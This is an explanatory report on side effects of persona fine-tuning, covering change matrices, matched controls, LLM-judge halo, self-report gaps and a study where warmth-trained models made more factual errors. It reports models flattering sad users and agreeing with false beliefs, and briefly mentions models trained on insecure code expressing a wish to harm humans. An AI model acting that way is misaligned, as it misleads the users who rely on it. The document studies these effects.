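# Side Effects of Persona Fine-Tuning: Which Behavioral Traits Change Together in Language Models

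## What is persona fine-tuning, and what is an off-target change?

Persona fine-tuning, which developers also call character training, is the further training of a finished language model to change its tone or character. For example, a company that wants its chat assistant to be warmer, blunter, more playful or more careful can train it on examples of that manner. The training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute every answer. The model's medical knowledge, programming skill and tendency to refuse certain requests depend on the same weights, so training aimed at tone can change those too. An off-target change is a change in behavior that the developer did not intend.

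### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they run the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting model is knowledgeable but does not yet hold a conversation. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a model with further training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

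This further training is called post-training, and its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to assign each answer a higher probability, token by token. A person or another model must first write the good answers.

Often it is easier to recognize a better answer than to write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes use of this. People (today often another model) compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer wins. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the weights toward answers with high scores. In symbols, the developer looks for the model π that maximizes

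$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and D_KL measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved away from that copy. The number β sets the price of moving. This penalty looks like a safeguard against side effects, and in part it is one. But it limits the total amount of movement on the training prompts. It does not pick out which behaviors may move, and it puts no direct price on changes that appear only with other prompts.

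Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. The developer supplies pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities again measured against the frozen copy.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic propose that a pretrained model has learned to simulate many characters, because predicting human writing requires it, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, persona fine-tuning further modifies an existing character, whose traits may carry associations from the stories, forums and transcripts where those traits appeared in the pretraining data.

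### Changing the character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) gives the most fully documented public recipe. It trained three small open-weight models to take on eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and sycophantic ones. Each persona had a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona begins, "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the small model to favor the larger model's answers over its own. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 replies to prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides. The last step was supervised fine-tuning on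 these 12,000 texts.

None of these steps is specific to character training. Lambert observes in *An Introduction to Character Training* that developers generally use ordinary post-training methods to shape a model's manner.

Maiya and colleagues trained adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind of adapter, learns a correction ΔW for each original weight matrix W, and the model computes with W + ΔW. The correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, so training has far fewer numbers to set. Because ΔW is kept separate from W, a developer can remove it, double it, reverse its sign or add it to another correction. *Persona Cartography*, a project that trained adapters for the Big Five dimensions of human personality, uses this arithmetic to strengthen or weaken traits. While an adapter is attached, it is used in computing every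 answer, including answers on topics that the training never covered.

Two other methods change character without training. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, and the behavior disappears when the prompt is removed. Activation steering changes the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. A researcher averages the activations over answers that show a trait and subtracts the average over answers that don't. The result is a direction v, called a persona vector. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes pushes its answers toward the trait. Lambert ranks prompting lowest in both effect and effort, then steering, then training. When Maiya and colleagues told their models to stop playing a character, the models with system prompts did so easily, the results of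 steering varied between models, and the trained models mostly stayed in character.

Commercial products combine these methods. ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality was a system prompt, but OpenAI also rewarded the model during training for portraying that personality well. That reward caused the best-known harmless side effect.

### Trait, target, off-target change, entanglement

A trait is a behavioral tendency that someone can describe in a few words and score in a model's answers. Politeness is an everyday case: two readers with the same instructions would mostly agree on which of two emails is the more polite. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, turn the idea into a number. They sample a model's answers to questions on one topic, have a second language model judge each answer, and take the fraction that shows the trait. (They say "persona"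 where "trait" is meant here; their two cases are "unsafe" and "sycophantic".)

The target is the trait the developer sets out to change. If a bank finds its assistant too stiff and trains it to sound friendlier, friendliness is the target.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example of an off-target change. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the habit to the reward for the Nerdy personality, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned a creature. Nobody had asked for this habit, and it also appeared in answers to users who had never selected Nerdy.

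Trait entanglement is a link between traits inside a model that causes training one up or down to shift another. Suppose the bank's friendlier assistant starts telling customers that their faulty sums are correct. If it does so because friendliness and agreement use some of the same parts of the network, the two traits are entangled.

An off-target change is an observation, and entanglement is only one possible explanation for it. The goblin case doesn't require a deep link between nerdiness and goblins, because the reward directly favored mentions of the creatures. The training procedure itself can also cause off-target changes. *Persona Cartography* trained a control adapter whose constitution instructed the model to keep all five personality dimensions unchanged. The adapter still changed how often Llama 3.1 8B apologized for mistakes it had not made, by almost as much as the adapter for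 higher agreeableness did.

### Behaviors that can be scored

A model's tone can be measured. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions. They scored warmth with a metric for whether the wording is more like talk between friends than between strangers, and human raters confirmed that the trained models came across as warmer.

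Factual accuracy is the share of questions with checkable answers that a model answers correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues drew their questions from sets covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exams. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers compared its grades with human grades.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Measuring it requires a comparison, because a model that doesn't know the answer will be wrong whatever the user believes. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore asked each question twice, once on its own and once with a mistaken belief added. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and add that it is probably London. Additional errors in the second version indicate sycophancy.

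Whether a model is wrong to refuse a request depends on the request, so evaluators keep two rates. Harmful compliance is how often the model answers requests it should refuse, and over-refusal is how often it refuses requests it should answer, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Either rate alone is easy to do well on, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect record on harmful compliance. Both rates can also depend on which prompts the evaluator picks. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), an audit of steering methods, uses three sets of safety prompts, explaining that they test different aspects of safety, and cautions that its results may not carry over to other sets.

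Code quality is the most loosely defined of these terms. Correctness is the part that is easy to score, by counting how many tests a program passes. Security and maintainability need separate scores, because a program can pass every test and still leave a database open to intruders or be too tangled for other programmers to change.

### Spread and coupling

Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe medical advice, and the models then gave unsafe advice about do-it-yourself repairs too. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm, and the models made more factual errors. These are different kinds of change, although people tend to describe both as "fine-tuning generalizes in surprising ways".

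The first is spread, where a trait trained on one topic or in one setting also appears in another. For example, the bank might train its assistant to be friendly about loans and find that it also becomes friendly about lost cards. The second is coupling, where training one trait changes a different trait, possibly on the same topic. Friendliness and accuracy are coupled if training the assistant to be friendly about loans also makes it start misquoting the interest rate.

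Developers can detect spread by applying the same score to new topics, but detecting coupling requires new scores, possibly applied to the old topics. Some spread is usually the goal, because a persona should persist when the user changes the subject. Coupling is unintended, though it can be beneficial. Evidence about one is also poor evidence about the other. For example, a precise law for how unsafe advice spreads from medicine to carpentry would not establish whether warmth reduces accuracy.

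Whether a change counts as spread or coupling depends on how broadly the trait is defined. In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm humans. This is spread from programming to conversation if the trait is "harmfulness", but coupling with a second trait, hostility, if the trait is "writing insecure code". Since neither description is wrong, researchers can fix the description and the scoring rubric before looking at the results. The change then counts as spread if the same rubric detects the behavior in both places, and as coupling if a second rubric is needed. This classifies the change but doesn't explain what caused it. On the view of Marks and colleagues, both could have the same cause, because training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and such a character has other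 habits and talks about other things.

### Why tone might be expected to move alone

A developer who changes only a model's tone has decent reasons to expect everything else to stay the same. The oldest is the view that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training only selects the format in which the model presents it. Lambert recalls that people used to describe fine-tuning as "just style transfer", but now prefers to say that post-training draws out abilities the model already has. That description still attributes most of the knowledge to pretraining.

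Ibrahim and colleagues built their warm training examples by rewriting existing answers in a friendlier style, with the instruction to keep the content, so they weren't trying to teach the models false facts. Maiya and colleagues describe their method as changing "manner over content". When asked where to buy steroids, their original Llama model declines in one flat sentence, and the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions also decline, each in its own voice. Maiya and colleagues found little or no loss on common tests of general ability.

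*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that personality traits appear inside a model as approximately orthogonal directions, meaning that they are nearly at right angles. Moving along one such direction leaves the position along another almost unchanged, which is another reason to expect that traits can be changed separately. This argument is weaker for fine-tuning, because training can change the weights in any way that lowers the loss, and later layers can mix traits that were separate in an earlier one.

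Product pages encourage the same expectation. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* tells users that they can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe", and another OpenAI help page says that choosing a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. Both pages describe a setting that users pick from a menu, so their claims don't cover retraining, but they too present style as something that can change on its own.

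Ibrahim and colleagues start from the observation that people who want to seem warm soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting a friend who is having a bad week. Warmth and accommodation therefore often appear together in the human writing that models learn from, so training a model to be warmer may also make it more accommodating, even if every training example is accurate. General ability tests can miss this change. The warm models were more likely than the originals to tell a sad user that the Earth is flat, but they did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics, apart from one small model that did worse on general knowledge.

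## How can a change beyond the target be measured?

Suppose a company trains its assistant to be warmer, and the new version answers 27% of test questions wrongly. The warmth may not be the cause, because the original model may have made just as many errors, or the training procedure may raise the error rate whatever trait the examples show. To separate these possibilities, a developer needs scores from three models: the original, the persona model and a matched control, which is trained by the same procedure on the same prompts but with responses that lack the target trait. The developer gives all three the same test prompts and scores their answers in the same way.

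### The change matrix

The developer subtracts the original model's score from each fine-tuned model's score and records the differences in a change matrix, a table with one row per fine-tuned model and one column per behavior. Handa, Wu and colleagues also use differences within a run to compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering in *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*.

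The numbers in the following example are invented. Each column is a percentage, and higher is worse in all four.

| | Wrong answers | Agreement with users' mistakes | Over-refusals | Programs that fail tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (score) | 20 | 15 | 8 | 30 |
| Warm (change) | +7 | +14 | −1 | +5 |
| Blunt (change) | +1 | 0 | −3 | +6 |
| Playful (change) | +2 | +5 | +4 | +4 |
| Matched control (change) | +1 | +5 | 0 | +5 |

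Subtracting the control's changes changes the conclusions about these personas. Without the last row, every persona would seem to harm programming, playfulness would seem to make the model more sycophantic, and bluntness would seem to have no effect on sycophancy.

| | Wrong answers | Agreement with users' mistakes | Over-refusals | Programs that fail tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | +6 | +9 | −1 | 0 |
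| Blunt | 0 | −5 | −3 | +1 |
| Playful | +1 | 0 | +4 | −1 |

Compared with the control, the harm to programming almost disappears, because the control's programming got worse too. Something in the procedure must be responsible, perhaps a shortage of code in the training examples. Playfulness no longer affects sycophancy. Bluntness reduces sycophancy by five points, an effect that was hidden before because the procedure itself increases sycophancy. The warm persona still affects sycophancy, but by about a third less.

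The first table still matters because customers would receive the warm model with its worse code, whatever the cause. The second table is more useful for deciding what to fix, but it assumes that the effects of the procedure and the persona add together, which they may not. The developer should also score the target trait, since a row of zeros could just mean that the persona training failed.

Finding a good control is hard. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a "cold" style, direct and emotionally neutral, and trained three of their five models on them. They used identical training settings for the two open-weight models, but for GPT-4o, which they could train only through OpenAI's service, the cold version needed a lower learning rate to stay stable. The cold models are a good check on whether any fine-tuning on those conversations would cause errors. But coldness is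 closer to the opposite of warmth than to its absence, so if coldness improved accuracy, the gap between the warm and cold models would overstate the harm from warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues guarded against this by also comparing the cold models with the originals. *Persona Cartography* used a seemingly more neutral control, a constitution that instructs the model to keep its personality unchanged, but it still changed the model's behavior. Another control could use answers rewritten by the same larger model without changing their style.

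Using identical prompts also makes small changes easier to detect. Say the original model gets 200 of 500 questions wrong and the persona model gets 230 wrong (invented numbers again). If 40 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, chance is a very poor explanation, because 50 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about once in 42,000 tries. If 165 went from right to wrong and 135 from wrong to right, the net change is still 30 questions, but 300 tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in ten. McNemar's test, which Ibrahim and colleagues used to compare original and warm models, is based only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

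### One score for a whole row

With many models and many behaviors, it is tempting to reduce each row to a single number. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, propose one for activation steering, and it carries over directly to fine-tuning. They call it entanglement:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{ood}}|}\sum_{d \in P_{\text{ood}}}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

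Here P_ood is the set of test datasets outside the target behavior, y_d is the original model's score on dataset d, and y_d^steered is the score after the intervention. The formula squares each off-target change, averages the squares and takes the square root. In other words, it is the root mean square of the changes. (Despite its name, it measures off-target change from any cause, and does not establish a link between traits inside the model.)

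None of the four behaviors in the invented example is a target, so all four count. For the warm persona, after subtracting the control, the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2 + 9^2 + (-1)^2 + 0^2}{4}} = \sqrt{29.5} \approx 5.4$$

Without that subtraction the score is 8.2. The control's own score is 3.6, although nobody gave it a persona.

Squaring removes the signs, so a persona that reduced wrong answers by six points and sycophancy by nine, and raised over-refusals by one, would also score 5.4, even though most developers would be very pleased with it. With sycophancy, a developer mostly wants to know whether it rose or fell. For some other behaviors, dropping the sign is reasonable. One of the SteeringSafety datasets, for example, measures how often a model agrees with left-leaning rather than right-leaning opinions, and a developer trying to reduce false statements presumably wants no shift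 in either direction.

The score also depends heavily on which tests are in the set. Adding two tests on which the warm persona changes nothing, such as school mathematics and general knowledge, lowers the same model's score from 5.4 to 4.4. Adding three more sycophancy tests instead, each showing +9, raises it to 7.2. Siu and colleagues use 18 datasets grouped into nine "perspectives", including refusal, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviors such as sycophancy, reasoning, and normative judgment, which includes political views. This set is broad, but another reasonable set would give different scores, so comparisons make sense only between models scored on the same tests.

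Noise also tends to raise the score. Random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel in an ordinary average, but squaring makes them all positive, so they add up instead. If each of the four changes were pure chance with a typical size of two points, the score would be about two instead of zero.

Siu and colleagues deliberately report side effects as absolute changes. Their separate score for success on the target divides each gain by the room left to improve, since going from 90% to 95% is harder than going from 10% to 15%. Scaling side effects the same way would produce absurd results, because a rise from 99% to 100% would count as much as a rise from 0% to 100%. They also publish the changes for each model and method separately, and these show that the side effects of steering vary between models.

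### Is the trait responsible?

Tracking how a change grows during training can rule out explanations that a control does not. Ibrahim and colleagues saved copies of their open-weight models at eight points, from half an epoch to ten epochs (an epoch is one complete pass through the training data). Warmth rose steeply during the first two epochs and then leveled off, so they used the two-epoch versions for their main tests. If warmth causes errors, errors should also rise steeply in the first two epochs, much as a response follows the dose in a dose-response curve in medicine. If errors instead kept climbing until the tenth epoch while warmth stayed flat, that would suggest overtraining. The control needs scores at the same points, because the amount of training increases along with the trait.

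A developer can also vary the dose by scaling or reversing an adapter, which requires no new training. If two traits are simply linked, reversing the adapter should also reverse the change in the second trait, whereas general damage to the network should lower accuracy in both directions. High doses are less informative. When *Persona Cartography* combined five adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, scores on a general knowledge test tended to fall as the total strength grew, so a drop in accuracy at high strength may have little to do with any particular trait.

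Chance also enters during training. A number called the seed determines the order of the training examples and the adapter's random starting values, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models. Suppose sycophancy rises by 8, 9 and 10 points in three warm models, and changes by −2, 9 and 20 points in three others. The average is nine in both sets, but only the first gives a developer much reason to expect nine from the next run. Testing with more prompts would make one model's score more precise but do little to predict how the next model will differ.

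The main statistical analysis by Ibrahim and colleagues covers 439,792 answers, but these come from ten models, five original and five warm. Using five base models partly makes up for the lack of repeated training runs, because a fluke in one run is unlikely to recur in all five.

To pool results from several models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that an answer is wrong. Simplified, their basic equation is

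$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{task}} + \beta \cdot \text{warm}$$

where "warm" is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original. The term α allows each base model its own error rate, and γ allows each test its own difficulty. What remains for β is the difference between warm and original versions of the same model on the same test. They estimated β at 0.4266, which multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.5. A question with a 20% chance of a wrong answer would then have a chance of about 28%. Averaged over all questions, the increase was 7.43 percentage points.

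The same method can test rival explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often. Adding answer length to the equation reduced the effect of warmth only to 6.99 points, so brevity explains very little of it. But length is itself a result of the training, so if warmth caused errors partly by making answers shorter, controlling for length would remove a real part of the effect.

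### Judges and their errors

A program can count failed tests, but most columns in a change matrix depend on an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. To calibrate a judge, researchers have people score a sample of the same answers and compare the two sets of scores. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with 470 answers. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared their judge with four people on 200 responses, using a five-point scale. The judge matched the reference human score exactly on 64% of responses and was within one point on 98.5%.

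High agreement can still hide a systematic error, especially if agreement is measured by correlation. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1000, every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between .47 and .56, yet the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. Correlation can't detect this difference in severity, because subtracting 100 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

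A judge's constant severity cancels out in a change matrix because the same judge scores the model before and after training. It no longer cancels out if the judge changes in between. Sunkavalli tested five changes of judge version, and all of them shifted the scores, one by 133 points. A developer who scored the original model in spring and the persona model in autumn, with an upgraded judge, could record a large change even if the two models behaved identically. The safest remedy is to save the original model's answers and rescore them alongside the new ones. Regularly rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts.

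When the absolute score matters, developers can use human scores to correct the judge's scores. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the correctable error. Yang and colleagues use quantile mapping, which finds a score's rank among all the judge's scores and replaces the score with the average human score at about that rank. Developers have to fit such a correction once and apply it to every model, because fitting it separately for the original and the persona model would force both onto the same human distribution and erase the change.

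Halo is a more serious threat to the study of side effects. A rater shows halo when an overall impression influences scores that should be separate, as when a teacher gives a neatly written essay extra marks for its argument. In a change matrix, halo can create a link between traits that exists only in the judge's scores. Suppose training raises a model's warmth by 30 points and leaves its sycophancy unchanged, but the judge adds one point of sycophancy for every five points of warmth because friendly wording sounds like flattery. The matrix will show sycophancy rising by six points. Subtracting the control won't remove the error, because the control is no warmer than the original model. The false change will also grow with the dose and reappear with every seed and in every model family.

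The usual defense is to have the judge score one behavior at a time. In Sunkavalli's test, scoring each part of the rubric in a separate request halved halo, measured as the correlation that remained between a judge's sub-scores after accounting for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also scores criteria separately in its main runs, citing research on human raters that goes back to 1920. Separate requests also avoid an error that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, in which the score for one criterion depends on which other criteria the judge scores at the same time. Human raters are an imperfect reference, because Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges' halo was worse than that of trained people.

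Half of the halo effect remains because the judge still sees the friendly wording. A stronger defense is to measure the two traits with different instruments, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. Their warmth metric uses GPT-2, a small older model, to compare how probable an answer is after phrases like "My friend said" and after phrases like "The stranger said". Their accuracy questions have known answers, so a judge only has to check, for example, whether the answer named Paris, and the answer's friendliness is much less likely to affect the result.

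### Why not ask the model?

Questionnaires are cheaper to run than judged conversations. A developer could ask the model before and after training how strongly it agrees with statements about itself. Researchers have already given many models personality tests designed for people. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, compared the results of such tests with the text that models generate and concluded that the tests mischaracterize the models. But this could be because the questions were designed for people. A model might describe its sociability inaccurately and still report accurately that it tends to add disclaimers.

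*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this possibility with 300 new questionnaire items about behaviors typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or hedging. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. They were also very consistent, so the questionnaire was good by the usual internal standards.

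For comparison, Contreras collected 2,500 samples of behavior by giving each model 20 ordinary user prompts five times. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the samples, and three LLM judges rated all of them. The average correlation between the human and LLM ratings across the five traits was .51. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. The human ratings were noisy, but a perfect questionnaire could still have reached a correlation of .55 to .78 with them, depending on the trait. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, yet its correlation with self-description was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded.

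Verbosity was a partial exception, at .40, but that estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 25 models. Self-described verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

One result suggests that LLM judges can be misleading too. Self-described responsiveness correlated at .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings of the same trait. A developer who validated this questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have thought it worked fairly well. Contreras treats the finding as suggestive because it rests on one statistical test with no correction for the number of comparisons.

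ActTraitBench found better agreement between questionnaire answers and behavior, but it found this in people. Yang and colleagues designed short decision tasks, each meant to reveal one facet of personality. The participant chooses a number from 0 to 99 and explains the choice, and a judge turns the response into a trait score. The researchers tried the tasks on groups of 47 or 94 people and revised or replaced those that didn't match the participants' own questionnaire answers. The 11 remaining tasks had correlations of .21 to .54 with those answers, but some agreement was guaranteed because the researchers had selected the tasks for it.

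When 14 language models took the same tasks and questionnaire, large gaps appeared between their scores on the two. Yang and colleagues measure the gap as the squared difference between questionnaire score and task score, averaged over the Big Five. It was 0.445 for people and reached 2.170 for one model, MiniMax M2.5. Only three models had a smaller gap than people. One of them, the small Qwen3 1.7B, had close scores because it gave answers near the middle of the scale on both measures, which indicate little about personality.

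The two studies are therefore compatible, but they measure different things. Contreras tests whether people find models more cautious when the models describe themselves as more cautious. Yang and colleagues measure how far each model's description of itself is from its own decisions. A group of models could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Neither study compared a model before and after persona fine-tuning, and a questionnaire might still detect such a change even if it ranks different models poorly. The adapters in *Persona Cartography* shifted both questionnaire answers and judged text toward the intended traits. But *Persona Cartography* used a version of Maiya and colleagues' recipe, which includes training on the model's own self-descriptions. Questionnaire answers are similar to that training material, so they could change more than behavior does. Yang and colleagues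 found a similar gap when they assigned personas by prompt. In 12 of the 14 models, the questionnaire answers matched the assigned persona more closely than the decisions did.

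## What happens to accuracy and sycophancy when a model is trained to be warm?

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to sound warmer, and their error rates rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase varied a lot between models and was usually larger when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief. But another group later found drops in accuracy of about the same size after training that didn't change the tone, so it is less certain how much of the increase in errors comes from warmth itself.

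### Making and testing the warm models

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. Ibrahim and colleagues filtered out unsuitable material, sorted the rest by type of request (such as factual, creative, technical or advice) and sampled each type equally. They included conversations in which ChatGPT had refused a request, because training data without refusals might have taught the models to answer harmful requests. The sample contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers.

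GPT-4o then rewrote every answer as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend". Its instructions were to express empathy, reassure the user, validate their feelings and write informally, without changing any facts or adding much length.

The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o (8B means eight billion weights). For the four open-weight models, the researchers trained LoRA adapters of rank 8, meaning that the thin matrices behind each correction were eight numbers wide. The learning rate was 0.00001 and each batch had 16 examples. They trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which adjusts all of a model's weights.

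The researchers measured accuracy with four sets of questions: TriviaQA (trivia), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Disinfo (conspiracy theories) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They used all 125 Disinfo questions and 500 from each of the others. They also reworded the medical cases as a relative might describe them, so "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". The models replied in free text, and GPT-4o marked a reply as correct if any part of it matched the right answer, which is a lenient standard.

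The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Some of the new errors were unrelated to pleasing the user. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral Small apologized for an earlier mix-up, thanked the user for the correction and named John Swinney, who took over as leader that year.

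### Sad users, false beliefs and the "+10 to +30"

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a personal remark to the same questions. When the user expressed sadness, such as "feeling down about everything lately", the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. Anger, happiness and closeness did not reliably change it.

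The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 when the user also expressed any of the three emotions. Only part of the 11 points is extra sycophancy, because the warm models also made more errors when nobody suggested a wrong answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports a gap of 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one, which leaves about 3.4 points of extra sycophancy.

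The published abstract gives the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", a range that doesn't include the average of 7.43. The earlier version helps explain this because it lists the gap for every model and every kind of message, averaged over the four tests. The table below shows some of these gaps in percentage points, with an average over the five models in the last row.

| | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
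|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The full list has 90 combinations of model and message, and the gap reaches 10 points in about a third of them. Most of those involve Mistral Small or Qwen 32B. So "+10 to +30" describes the worse results rather than the typical one. (The averages here differ a little from the published ones, which come from a regression.)

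The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), reports the range of percentage-point increases as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a different claim. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, the increase is 10 percentage points, but the model makes 50% more mistakes. The average relative increase across the four tests was about 60%. The press release also reports that warm models are about 40% more likely to agree with false beliefs. This figure is also relative, and roughly matches an 11-point increase if the original models are wrong about a quarter of the time.

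The table also shows that sadness greatly widened the gap in Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed it in Mistral Small and GPT-4o. All five models got worse on average, which is decent evidence that warmth training would make other models worse too. The evidence of a special danger for sad users comes from three models in two families.

### Controls

The most important control was to fine-tune Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o to be cold, using the same conversations. Cold Qwen's accuracy stayed within about 1.3 points of the original model's in every condition, and cold Llama 70B was 4 to 8 points more accurate than the original. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. So fine-tuning on these conversations, with these settings, doesn't by itself make the models less accurate.

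GPT-4o may also have introduced factual errors while making the answers warmer. The researchers compared only 50 of the warm rewrites with the originals by hand. Even if all 50 were accurate, a sample that small can't rule out errors in nearly 6% of the data, or about 210 answers. But GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most errors in the warm data would have carried over into the cold data. Since the cold models didn't get worse, these errors probably don't explain why the warm models did.

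The cold control is weaker evidence about which part of the warm style causes the harm. The warm answers reassured users and validated their feelings, while the cold ones were concise and could keep their bullet points. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may differ in more than warmth. Training a model to validate feelings is also fairly close to training it to validate beliefs, so part of the "side effect", such as the warm model agreeing with a sad user that the Earth is flat, may be the target trait applied too broadly.

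The regression showed that the warm models' shorter answers account for very little of the increase in errors. Refusals make the medical results slightly harder to interpret. The researchers left refused questions out of the scores on every test except Disinfo, where a refusal counted as correct. The original Llama 8B declined 708 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version only 56, and Llama 70B changed in a similar way. If the originals were declining the hardest questions, the warm versions were scored on a harder set. This could account for at most five points of the MedQA increase in those two models, and for almost none in the other three, whose refusals hardly changed.

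General damage to the models would also have lowered their scores on standard tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% and GPT-4o from 84.3% to 82.2%, while the other three models stayed the same or improved slightly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no model lost more than three points. Refusals of the harmful requests in AdvBench changed by less than two points. Llama 8B, the only model with clear general damage, was also the one whose accuracy on plain questions barely fell. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for the errors. The tests are limited, though, because a model has little opportunity to be accommodating when it is choosing an option or calculating a number.

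Ibrahim and colleagues also used a system prompt, instead of training, to make models warm. Qwen 32B's accuracy fell by about 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama 70B's accuracy rose by 4 points on plain questions and stayed about the same when the user stated a false belief, although it did worse when the user was also sad or angry. A warm manner therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, at least in Llama 70B.

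### Training without a change of tone

None of these controls involved training a model on the same conversations with their original tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using three models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families with about eight billion weights each. They built a larger ShareGPT dataset of 15,870 conversations, then trained one version of each model on the original answers and another on warm rewrites.

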